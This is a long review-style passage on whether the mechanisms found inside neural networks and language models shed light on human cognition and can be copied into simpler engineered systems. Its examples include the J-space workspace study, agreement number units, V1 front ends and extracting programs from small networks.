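The tests supported no claim about a language model, not even the claim that its activity predicts brain activity better than the controls do. This is limited evidence against shared computations, because only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons produced a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The analysis therefore mostly failed to find the ordinary fit that other studies report. A result on the causal test also counted only if the model had passed the predictive test, so no model could pass the causal test.

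Jia tested whether the battery can detect real structure, and it partly succeeded. Brain recordings compared with other brain recordings passed the relational test in one dataset but not in another, and only simulated data passed all four tests. The results justify demanding stronger controls, but they are weak evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common. Jia limits the conclusion to the models and recordings tested, and accepts that controls this strict may remove some real effects of language.

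### Content, order and algorithm

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) separates the claim that a model's activity predicts the brain's from the claim that the two use the same algorithm, and notes that encoding models test only the first. The evidence on the first claim supports some shared content, probably including word meanings and what is happening in a story. The amount of shared content is uncertain because position and timing explain much of the fit in the datasets where researchers have checked. It is plausible that models and brains also process language in the same order, but the evidence comes mainly from three listeners, and the models' information about the next word could explain it.

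None of these results establishes a shared algorithm, and brain scores are badly suited to finding one. When Hadidi and colleagues corrected the early methods, transformers that read from left to right did not consistently score higher than transformers that see both sides of a word, or than recurrent networks. These models handle earlier words very differently. Raugel and colleagues think a recurrent network's running state is closer to what a brain could do than a transformer's access to all the preceding text. But if both kinds of model predict brain activity about equally well, we can't use their scores to determine which method the brain uses.

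## What findings about networks could reveal about human cognition

Brain scores are a poor way to find out which algorithm people use, but researchers can still use a network to find an algorithm to test. They identify a mechanism in the network, work out what people would do if they used it too, and test that prediction in an experiment. The experiment is most informative if rival accounts of human thinking predict a different result.

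Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. To find out whether some people do the same when they add quickly in their heads, we could look at their mistakes, since either method can produce correct answers. On 36 + 59, someone who uses the schoolbook method but forgets to carry the 1 will say 85. Someone who combines a poor estimate with the correct last digit might say 85 or 105. Answers that are ten too high on sums like this would therefore favour the estimate method, while answers that are ten too low would fit either.

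Until someone runs such a test, the model shows one way to add, but not whether people add that way. Even so, a single network can refute the theory that a task requires a certain mechanism by doing the task without it, however unlike a brain the network is.

### How much a successful prediction should count

Bayes' rule separates two things that affect how convinced we should be:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if people use the mechanism) / P(result if they don't)

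Suppose a result is 90% likely if people use the mechanism and 30% likely if they don't. Observing the result then triples the odds that people use it. Someone who thought the mechanism 50% likely should raise that estimate to 75%, and someone who started at 10% should move to 25%. If the result is 90% likely either way, observing it shouldn't change either estimate.

The three views of convergence affect how strongly we should expect people to share a network's mechanism before we test them for it. The contravariance principle makes sharing likely if people and the network both do a hard task well and the task requires the mechanism. It offers little support if the network uses the mechanism on rare inputs. The Platonic hypothesis supports shared content more than shared processing steps. For example, a person and a language model probably both represent the fact that spiders have eight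 legs, but they may retrieve it differently. According to the Umwelt hypothesis, we should first ask whether people and the network work under similar limits, such as limits on memory.

Whichever of these views is right, findings about networks still have to be tested in brains. Researchers first found high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. When they later compared the detectors with mouse cells, the two were similar but not identical.

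### Number units and nested sentences

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. People sometimes wrongly use "is". To avoid this error, a listener or a network has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural until the verb, despite any nouns in between.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) built on an earlier study of a recurrent network trained to predict the next word in English text. Only two of the network's 1,300 units were crucial for carrying grammatical number over a long distance. Switching off one reduced accuracy towards chance for singular subjects, and switching off the other did the same for plural subjects.

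The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose units have gates that control when they take in new information and erase the old. A long-range number unit stores the subject's grammatical number and keeps its input gate closed until the verb, so the singular "cabinet" can't overwrite the plural stored from "keys". Other units also record number, but each new noun or verb replaces what they hold.

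Lakretz and colleagues then examined 20 networks trained on Italian text from different random starts. In all of them, switching off fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Nineteen stored grammatical number in the same general way, although some used one unit for both singular and plural and others used separate units. A few units also encoded gender. The task may not be the only reason for this similarity. The researchers suspect that LSTM gates encourage it, because each gate acts directly on a single unit.

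If so few units carry number over long distances, the network should struggle when it has to remember two subjects at once. The researchers tested this with four kinds of Italian sentence, whose beginnings are translated here:

| Type | Example | Expected accuracy on the first subject's verb | Expected accuracy on the second subject's verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Good | Good |
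| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good | Good |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | Good | No firm prediction |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Good | Poor |

In the successive sentences, the network no longer needs "son" after "says", so it can reuse its long-range units. In the nested ones, it has to store "son" until the outer verb, "avoids". If we change "son" to "sons", the long-range units hold "plural" when the inner verb arrives, and the short-range units have already replaced "girl" with "fathers". The network should then wrongly predict "love".

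The network behaved as predicted. It made almost no errors on the successive sentences. On the long nested sentences, it chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one when the two subjects differed in number. On the short nested sentences, it made many errors but did better than chance.

The researchers derived two predictions about people from this. When the subjects differ in number, people should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. They should also make more errors on the inner verb when a phrase such as "next to the fathers" separates it from its subject. The first prediction is more surprising because the outer verb is always further from its subject, so a theory based on distance alone would predict more errors there.

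Sixty-one Italian-speaking students each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number. As predicted, a mismatch between the subjects caused more extra errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, in both short and long nested sentences. But the added phrase in the long sentences didn't significantly increase this effect on the inner verb. People did slightly better than chance on the hardest sentences, while the network did worse than chance.

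The successful prediction counts against the distance-based theory. It is also hard to reconcile with a theory in which a noun's number spreads upwards through the grammatical structure, because the interfering subject here is higher than the inner verb. Number units aren't the only possible explanation, though. In other theories, each verb retrieves its subject from memory and similar nouns compete to be retrieved, which could also cause errors on the inner verb.

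The failed prediction depended more directly on the network's mechanism, so its failure is a good reason to doubt that people remember grammatical number in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may differ only in capacity, and can track two long-distance subjects but would fail on three. That is possible, but it needs its own experiment. Long nested sentences are also rare in ordinary text, so a network can learn to predict words well without handling them. Because the task rarely includes such sentences, the contravariance principle gives little reason to expect networks and people to process them in the same way.

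Later work on transformers weakened the link between the errors and the number units. In 2021, Lakretz and other colleagues tested four transformers on short and long nested sentences. The transformers did better than people on the short ones, with nearly perfect scores, but adding three words before the inner verb pushed them below chance. Transformers have no gated units that must hold one subject's number from word to word, so very different mechanisms can produce the same failure.

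Andrew Lampinen then argued in 2022 that the comparison with people had been unfair, because the students had received instructions, practice and feedback after every sentence, while the models had received none. When Lampinen first gave a larger transformer a few example sentences, it did better than people had, even on more deeply nested sentences. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment. At least part of the apparent difference between human and artificial grammar therefore came from how each had been tested.

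### Predicting choices without sharing a strategy

The number units only partly explained human errors, but because researchers knew how the units worked, they could make a testable prediction. Researchers may learn less from a network that predicts people's behaviour much more accurately. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did.

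Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur could also do things that no person can. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall 256. When asked to respond quickly in a reaction-time test, it could give times of one millisecond. A transformer can use attention to look back at every digit in its input, and it can write down any reaction time because the number doesn't depend on how long it took to answer.

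Centaur can still be useful despite this objection. If it predicts choices that a simpler theory misses, those choices must follow some pattern, and psychologists can look for it. But even very accurate predictions can't show that Centaur and people use the same strategy if different strategies would lead to the same choices in the experiments it learned from. To tell the strategies apart, a memory test, for example, has to use lists long enough for human memory to fail.

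### Sparse features as a description of brain responses

Networks can also help describe what different parts of the brain respond to, without serving as models of how the brain works. An encoding model usually predicts brain activity from thousands of units with no known meaning. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) replaced those units with features from a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a recognisable meaning. It also included surprisal as a measure of how hard a sentence is to process.

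Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a powerful brain scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and averaged each of about 32,000 sparse features over each sentence. For every *voxel*, a small piece of the brain image, one regression selected the most useful features, 18 on average. A second regression used those features and surprisal to predict the voxel's response to sentences held out from both regressions.

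The sparse features predicted the responses about as well as the model's original activity did, and they gave the researchers a readable description of those responses. For example, voxels that responded more strongly to abstract sentences usually responded less to sentences about places and scenes, and more to sentences about emotions and relationships.

Surprisal alone predicted responses relatively well in the frontal language areas. In one of them, the middle frontal gyrus, adding features of the sentence's content did not significantly improve the predictions. Adding content markedly improved predictions for the temporal areas, which are further back and lower down. In two other datasets, one from people reading sentences and one from people listening to stories, the gain from adding content was again smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the front of the temporal lobe.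 For the story analysis, the researchers also held out whole stories for testing, which avoids a confound that inflated earlier brain scores.

Lepori and colleagues found the same division in smaller groups of voxels. Surprisal was enough for voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but not for those that respond to abstract or concrete ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between language areas, because they grouped the voxels by their responses to the same 200 sentences but located the areas with a separate scan.

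Even in the frontal areas, the result doesn't show that the brain calculates surprisal. Difficult sentences may also require more attention or memory, and either could raise activity. One of the most commonly selected features in the language areas mainly tracks how many fragments the model splits a sentence into. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a higher count probably reflects more rare words, which the model splits more often. The feature's selection doesn't imply that the brain divides words in the same places.

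The method also led to a new hypothesis. Some voxels responded reliably to language but fitted neither the difficulty pattern nor the abstract–concrete one. A few of these shared ten features, several of which concerned people, emotions and relationships. Lepori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,490 other voxels, without using their location. In five of the eight participants, 80% of the matching voxels lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of voxels that the features predicted well but with a different pattern. The other three participants had few or no matching voxels. The researchers hadn't given these participants a task about other minds, so a natural next step would be to do that and see whether the same voxels respond.

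The features that best predicted brain activity also provide evidence about convergence. This sparse autoencoder learns its features in order, from general to specific, and the 128 most general ones predicted activity in the language areas better than all the others combined. That fits the Platonic hypothesis, since a language model and a brain could share broad categories while differing in detail. But the scanner may have missed finer distinctions that the brain makes.

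### A workspace in a language model

In the third case, the reasoning began with a theory about people, *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can use. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory that describes the neurons involved.

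In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied only whether information is available for report and reasoning, and took no position on whether a model has experiences.

They began by looking for activity that a model could put into words. A *Jacobian* is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in its activity would affect the last layer, both at the same word and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

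J = average of (change in the last layer) / (small change in this layer)

Combining J with the weights that turn the last layer into words gives one direction for each word or word fragment the model can produce. The *Jacobian lens* measures how strongly the activity in a layer points along each of these directions.

In an invented example with two units, raising the first unit by 1 adds 3 to the score for "spider" in one text and 1 in another. Raising the second by 1 adds 2 in one text and subtracts 2 in the other. The averages are 2 and 0, so the direction for "spider" is (2, 0). The second unit has a weight of 0 because it has no consistent effect on whether the model outputs "spider". If the units' activities are 0.5 and 4, the lens gives "spider" a score of 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1.

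The researchers use the name *J-space* for the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer.

### What happens when researchers edit the J-space

The main experiments swap one word for another in the model's activity. The researchers measure how much of each word's direction the activity contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. For example, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, the swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

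If the J-space only recorded reasoning that happened elsewhere, changing it wouldn't change the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such a record to a scoreboard, which shows the score without affecting the game.

A concept's direction in the J-space might still be only one of several that work equally well. To check, the researchers used another method to find the whole pattern of activity for each hidden concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside was only about 10% to 15% of the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the J-space later on, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of questions.

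They tested four other properties that the theory associates with conscious access:

- The model can report what is in the J-space. Asked to think of a sport, it said "soccer", but after a swap it said "rugby".
- It can bring things into the J-space on request. Told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly while "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens.
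- Different processes can use the same content. A swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. This was far from reliable, since only 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 at double strength.
- Routine processing doesn't depend on it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was dealing with a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

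The last result is the most informative about how the model is organised. The fact that the passage is Spanish guides the model's writing by one route and its answers by another. Counting characters gave a similar result. No count appeared in the J-space when the model only had to break lines at the right width, but numbers appeared when it had to state the count, and changing them changed its answer.

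Removing the strongest J-space contents reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero at the highest setting, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. With these contents removed, the model did much better at mathematics when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold them internally.

### Whether it is a workspace

A set of reportable representations need not form a single workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish three claims: that a model has some representations with special properties such as being reportable, that it has a unified stream of them, and that it has a full workspace connecting separate specialised processes. They find strong evidence for the first claim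 but want more for the other two. For instance, facts useful in arithmetic and facts useful in fiction might be reportable for separate reasons and have little influence on each other.

They also point out that the method could make the J-space look more like a workspace than it is. The next layer amplifies lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, which the Anthropic researchers interpret as a sign of broadcasting. But the lens selects directions because they affect later words, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too. The swaps are better evidence, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that changing "spider" to "ant" will change the number of legs the model gives.

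Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), from the same set of commentaries, are more enthusiastic. They accept that the J-space resembles the workspace in their theory in five ways: its contents are reportable, its capacity is limited, many parts of the model can read from it and write to it, the same content can serve many purposes, and it supports deliberate reasoning while routine processing happens outside it. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They developed the theory, so they have an interest in its success, and they discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress.

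Dehaene and Naccache were less sure about *ignition*. In people, a faint picture tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade away. After they raised this, the Anthropic researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it mostly matched one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a step towards ignition but not a full demonstration of it.

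Another concern was capacity. People can keep only three or four things in mind, while the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, though many of these were related words for one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer, which is closer to the human limit. However, a model can also use attention to look back at earlier words, which people can't do with a conversation.

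The brain keeps a thought active through loops of connections, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each word. Its successive layers, and the words it generates that are fed back in as input, may partly make up for the lack of loops. The model also has no body. Its weights don't change as a result of a conversation, so it keeps no lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

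They also proposed giving the model tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, people can learn that one stimulus predicts another without being aware of the link if the two overlap, but they need to be aware of it if a second or two separates them. In a rough equivalent for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Early results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the model's predictions when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

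### What the workspace finding says about people

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be "a universal computational solution to the problem of flexible processing" that brains and machines both converge on. Convergence is a serious possibility because nobody designed the J-space. Under the contravariance principle, we would also expect convergence if flexible reasoning is hard and few arrangements can support it. But the models learned from text by people who presumably have workspaces, and almost everything the models produce is also text. A defender of the Umwelt hypothesis could attribute the resemblance to these shared conditions. The Anthropic researchers think the J-space may be organised around words because words are the model's only way to act, and they predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part.

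So far, the finding mostly shows how a system could separate flexible reasoning from routine processing. It suggests that this doesn't require loops of connections, at least over a few steps, although the brain may still rely on them. It hasn't yet led to a successful new prediction about people, because nearly all the tests were for whether the model had a feature already known in people.

One of Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions uses a finding about Claude to raise a question about the brain. Their original theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections to distant areas. In Claude, the same units carry the contents of the J-space and other information, along different directions. Recordings from large numbers of neurons in the prefrontal cortex could show which arrangement the brain uses. Dehaene and Naccache expect dedicated neurons, because brains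 and computers face different physical limits. If the same neurons carried both kinds of information, as in Claude, researchers would have to revise the original theory.

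## Building cheaper and more reliable systems from known mechanisms

Engineers can build a pocket calculator without studying a brain or training a network, because they know how to add. Some researchers hope to do the same with parts of vision and language. If a computation is task-inherent, every system that does the task well uses some version of it. Researchers could then identify it once, in whichever network is easiest to study, and write it directly into a simpler system. The new system would have fewer parts, and its builders would know when it fails because they chose each part.

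An engineer needs only one mechanism that works, so even a network-specific mechanism can be worth copying. If the task itself requires the mechanism, engineers have more reason to expect the copy to be useful in many other systems. That would also mean that nobody will find a way to do the task without that computation, however many resources it uses.

### Learning from a model without deploying it

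The most ambitious version of the idea is *microscope AI*, which Evan Hubinger described in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary of conversations with Olah. Researchers would train a model to predict some body of data, inspect what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. The model would never take actions or give advice. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, a tool that produces translations, with a microscope that would show users the knowledge of language inside the model.

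Olah also hoped for what he called deliberate design, in which engineers use their understanding of networks to improve them, instead of trying changes until a score goes up. He compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had only seen bridges built that way might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

Hubinger reports that Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act. Olah believed a network could be fully translated into readable code, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. People would not run a program that long to save effort.

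In a small example from chess, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions and then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. The study had only four players, and practice alone might explain some of their improvement. But if the concepts helped, the players could use them without running AlphaZero.

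### Writing curve detectors by hand

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, a vision network, had already served as evidence that networks and brains converge. To test whether they understood these detectors, Cammarata, Goh, Olah and colleagues rebuilt them in *Curve Circuits* (2021), using a short program to fill in the weights of an empty network.

The researchers began with Gabor filters, each tuned to one angle. The next layers combine filters of similar angles along a line to detect short lines, then longer ones. A curve detector combines line detectors along an arc. An arch detector, for example, has positive weights from detectors of rising lines on the left, flat lines at the top and falling lines on the right. Rotating this pattern gives detectors for curves at other angles, so they had to design only one member of each family. The circuit has about 50,000 weights across five layers.

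Cammarata and colleagues tested the hand-written and learned detectors on drawn curves. The hand-written detectors responded much as the learned ones did across a range of sizes and angles, but handled changes in colour and texture less well. According to Olah, researchers can replace the learned weights in the original network with hand-written ones like these. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on photographs is then a harder test than using drawn curves, because photographs are full of the colours and textures that the hand-written detectors handle badly.

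Rebuilding the network this way made it simpler to describe but saved little or no computation. A short program generates the weights, but the result is still a convolutional network that has to apply its filters at every position in the image.

The original account of the curve detectors was also incomplete. It covered only single units, which left gaps in the range of angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. A network rebuilt from the original list of single units would have lacked these detectors.

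### A model of visual cortex at the front of a network

Engineers can copy a mechanism from the brain instead of from a network. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first stage of several image classifiers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1) and trained only the layers after it. They called the resulting networks VOneNets.

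The front end first applies Gabor filters whose angles, widths and sizes follow the distribution measured in monkeys. It then imitates two classic types of V1 cell. A model simple cell sets negative responses to zero. A model complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle, so it responds to a stripe regardless of its exact position. Finally, the front end adds random noise that grows with the response, as in real neurons.

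The researchers tested the networks on images with common corruptions, such as blur, and on *adversarial* images, which contain tiny changes designed to mislead the network. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the new front end raised accuracy on adversarial images from about 16% to 51%. Accuracy on corrupted images rose only from about 39% to 40%, and accuracy on clean images fell from about 76% to 72%. The meta-review from NeurIPS, which published the work, also described the networks as only "marginally more robust to image distortions".

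The front end also did not take less compute to run, since it has 512 channels, compared with 64 in the first layer of ResNet-50. Its weights need no training, but they are a tiny share of the network's total.

The reason for the improvement was unclear. One NeurIPS reviewer supported publication but remained somewhat sceptical, partly because the paper didn't clearly explain why a model of V1 should resist attacks. Later experiments identified some of the factors. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared a front end whose filters followed the distribution found in monkeys with one whose filters were spread evenly over the possible settings. The monkey-based front end was about 9% more accurate, in relative terms, on corrupted images, so a generic bank of edge filters doesn't fully explain the effect.

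The mixture of filters also involves a trade-off. According to a survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for fine detail makes a VOneNet more robust to blur but less robust to attacks. An engineer who expects blurred images could therefore leave those filters out. The survey describes a later system that combines several V1 models, each suited to a different kind of disturbance.

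Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added the stages before V1: the retina and the relay that connects it to the cortex. Their fixed filters subtract the brightness of a wide area from that of a small area at its centre, and other steps adjust for the overall light and contrast. They trained two standard classifiers, each four times, on small photographs and tested them on 75 kinds of disturbance. The table shows the gain in accuracy on disturbed images, relative to the same classifier without a fixed front end:

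| Fixed front end | Gain with ResNet18 | Gain with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and relay | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The gains partly add together, which suggests that the stages help in different ways. The networks with the new front ends lost between 0.7% and 4% of their accuracy on clean images. The effect also depended on the rest of the network. With both stages in place, blur was the disturbance that ResNet18 handled worst and VGG16 handled best. A well-understood part can therefore have unpredictable effects once engineers connect it to a trained network.

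*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* illustrates the same difficulty. As a video plays, activity in a visual system traces a path, and human vision seems to make this path straighter than it is in the raw pixels. A VOneNet straightened the paths inside its V1 block, but they became much more curved at the stage that adds noise, and later layers did not straighten them again. Training on adversarial images produced straighter paths, although animals receive no similar training.

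Hand-built systems remain competitive if the aim is only to model V1. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* compared modern networks with HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio designed by hand in 1999. The most modern networks matched V1 no better than HMAX did, and sometimes worse, but they were better models of inferior temporal cortex. Decades ago, researchers knew enough about the first stage of vision to model it by hand, but they still can't do this for the later stages.

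### Reusing a few filters throughout a network

In 2025, Zahra Babaiee and colleagues extended the use of fixed filters from the first stage of a network to every layer. They studied image-processing networks that alternate between sliding small filters over each channel separately and mixing the channels. Trained networks of this kind contain thousands of filters, but the researchers found that most were close to rescaled and shifted versions of only eight. Networks that used only these eight filters, frozen from the start, reached more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet. The filters resemble blurs, differences between blurs, and edge detectors, all of which engineers used long before deep learning.

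This is better evidence for reusable parts than the V1 front end, because accuracy stayed high on a difficult task. But most of the learned knowledge in these networks is in the mixing step. In a layer with 256 channels and 7 × 7 filters, the filters have 49 × 256 = 12,544 weights, while the mixing step has 256 × 256 = 65,536. Freezing every filter leaves 84% of the layer's weights to train, and the network still has to apply the filters when it runs.

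### Turning small networks into programs

Savings are much larger when researchers can replace a whole network with a short program. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT introduced a method called MIPS that does this automatically for small recurrent networks.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. The network's internal states often fall into a few clusters or onto a regular grid, and MIPS labels each state with whole numbers. It uses these labels to build a table of the next state and output for every combination of state and input. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it as a Python program.

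One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from right to left. If a and b are the digits and c is the network's state, the extracted rule amounts to this:

output = 1 if a + b + c is odd, otherwise 0

next c = 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, otherwise 0

The state is the carried digit. To add 11011 and 1111 (27 and 15), the rule starts in the rightmost column with a carry of 0. There, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it writes 1 and carries 1. Continuing to the left gives 101010, or 42. The program replaces many multiplications per digit with a few simple operations, and anyone can check that it works for numbers of any length.

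MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. All the tasks were simple enough that a person could have written the program, so the experiment tested the method without yet producing new knowledge. MIPS also depends on the network having a small number of distinct states, which an image classifier does not have.

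*MINAR* (2026) applied a similar idea to networks that work on maps of connected points. One network had learned to find shortest distances from a starting point, as the Bellman–Ford algorithm does. For each point, this algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance from the start to the distance between that neighbour and the point, and records the smallest total. If one neighbour is 4 from the start and 3 from the point, and another is 5 from the start and 1 from the point, the totals are 7 and 6, so the algorithm records 6.

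The network had 18,240 connections between units. All but one of the search methods found the same circuit of 10 weights, the smallest that an earlier theory allowed. On new maps, the circuit had a slightly lower error than the whole network, and removing it raised the network's error from about 0.05 to more than 21,000. This strongly supports the argument, since almost all of the network was unnecessary. But the researchers knew the algorithm in advance, and the network was already designed to take the smallest value.

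### Small circuits in larger models

Pruning also works on parts of ordinary classifiers, though less well. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* searched AlexNet for the connections that matter to each of its 1,000 categories. A typical category needed only 5% of the connections to keep 85% of its score on a test of how well the circuit could replace the full network. An engineer who wanted to recognise only one kind of object could therefore remove most of the connections, but would lose some accuracy. Fewer could be removed from a network that had to recognise every category, because different categories may need different connections.

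*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, tried to make circuits small by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero during training. The models learned to predict Python code, in which quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In one model, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the kind from the opening mark to the end of the text.

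Understanding a model's circuit can help researchers predict when the model will fail. For example, one circuit estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text. Researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to make mistakes.

These models are easier to understand, but they need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because computer chips are built for dense blocks of numbers. Their circuits are also incomplete explanations. When the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with its average activity, the models could still do the task. But the circuits were not fully faithful under *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If an explanation omits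 part of what a system does, we can't be sure when the system will fail.

Most practical uses of interpretability keep the original large model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on language models. It describes an approach in which researchers find the components responsible for a behaviour and adjust them in place to improve alignment, capability or efficiency.

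### Moving features from one model to another

If models share features, researchers can also save effort by finding the features in a small model and transferring them to a large one. The feature-matching studies of transformers and Mamba suggest this should often be possible. Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and colleagues tested it in 2025 by fitting an affine map between the activations of a smaller and a larger language model, then using it to transfer a sparse autoencoder.

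Training the larger model's autoencoder from this starting point took up to 50% less compute than training it from scratch. Transferred probes and *steering vectors* (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activity) often worked nearly as well as ones made for the larger model. Some features transferred better than others, and features for meaning behaved differently from features for the structure of text.

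This is a real saving, but in the cost of studying models. The larger model is just as expensive to run afterwards.

### Training vision models towards human judgments

When nobody knows the mechanism, engineers can still try to copy its results. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's odd-one-out judgments about sets of three pictures to train vision models to organise images more as people do.

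Human choices are expensive to collect, so the researchers first trained a teacher model to imitate them. They used the teacher to label a very large set of new image triples, then adjusted several existing vision models to match its labels. The models had often grouped pictures by features such as colour or background. After the adjustment, they were more likely to group animals with other animals, and their choices and uncertainty matched people's more closely for both broad and fine distinctions.

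The adjusted models also did better on ordinary machine-learning tests, learning new categories from fewer examples and classifying images that differed from their training data more accurately. This supports the idea that people's representations contain something useful that the models had lacked. It is weaker evidence that the tasks require human-like representations, because people also chose the categories in the tests. The method doesn't make a model cheaper to run, because it changes the weights but not the size of the network. Engineers also can't use it to predict when the model will fail.

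### Why a required computation can be expensive

The clear savings came from small tasks with exact rules. One reason is that the computation inherent to a task sets a minimum amount of work, which can be large. For example, sorting ten different numbers requires distinguishing among 3,628,800 possible orders. Each comparison of two numbers has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs must therefore sometimes use at least 22 comparisons. Understanding the task better can't reduce that number, but it can keep engineers from wasting time trying.

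Object recognition may require a large program for another reason. A program that tells 120 breeds of dog apart has to contain information about what each breed looks like. Much of a large network's size may be needed to store such facts, and a clearer description of how the network uses them wouldn't remove the need to store them.

The method that needs the least computation may be one that networks don't learn. In clock arithmetic, adding the numbers and subtracting 12 if necessary is far simpler than combining waves, as networks do. This reduction in computation comes from understanding the task, and copying the network's mechanism would lose most of it.

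### Shared mechanisms and shared errors

A copy of a mechanism has the same weaknesses as the original. For example, a perfect copy of the single-circle Pizza algorithm would fail on opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, but an engineer who understood the mechanism could foresee this and add a separate rule for them. Similarly, if most people misjudge a picture, a vision model that has learned to imitate human judgments well will misjudge it too, and nobody may notice the error.

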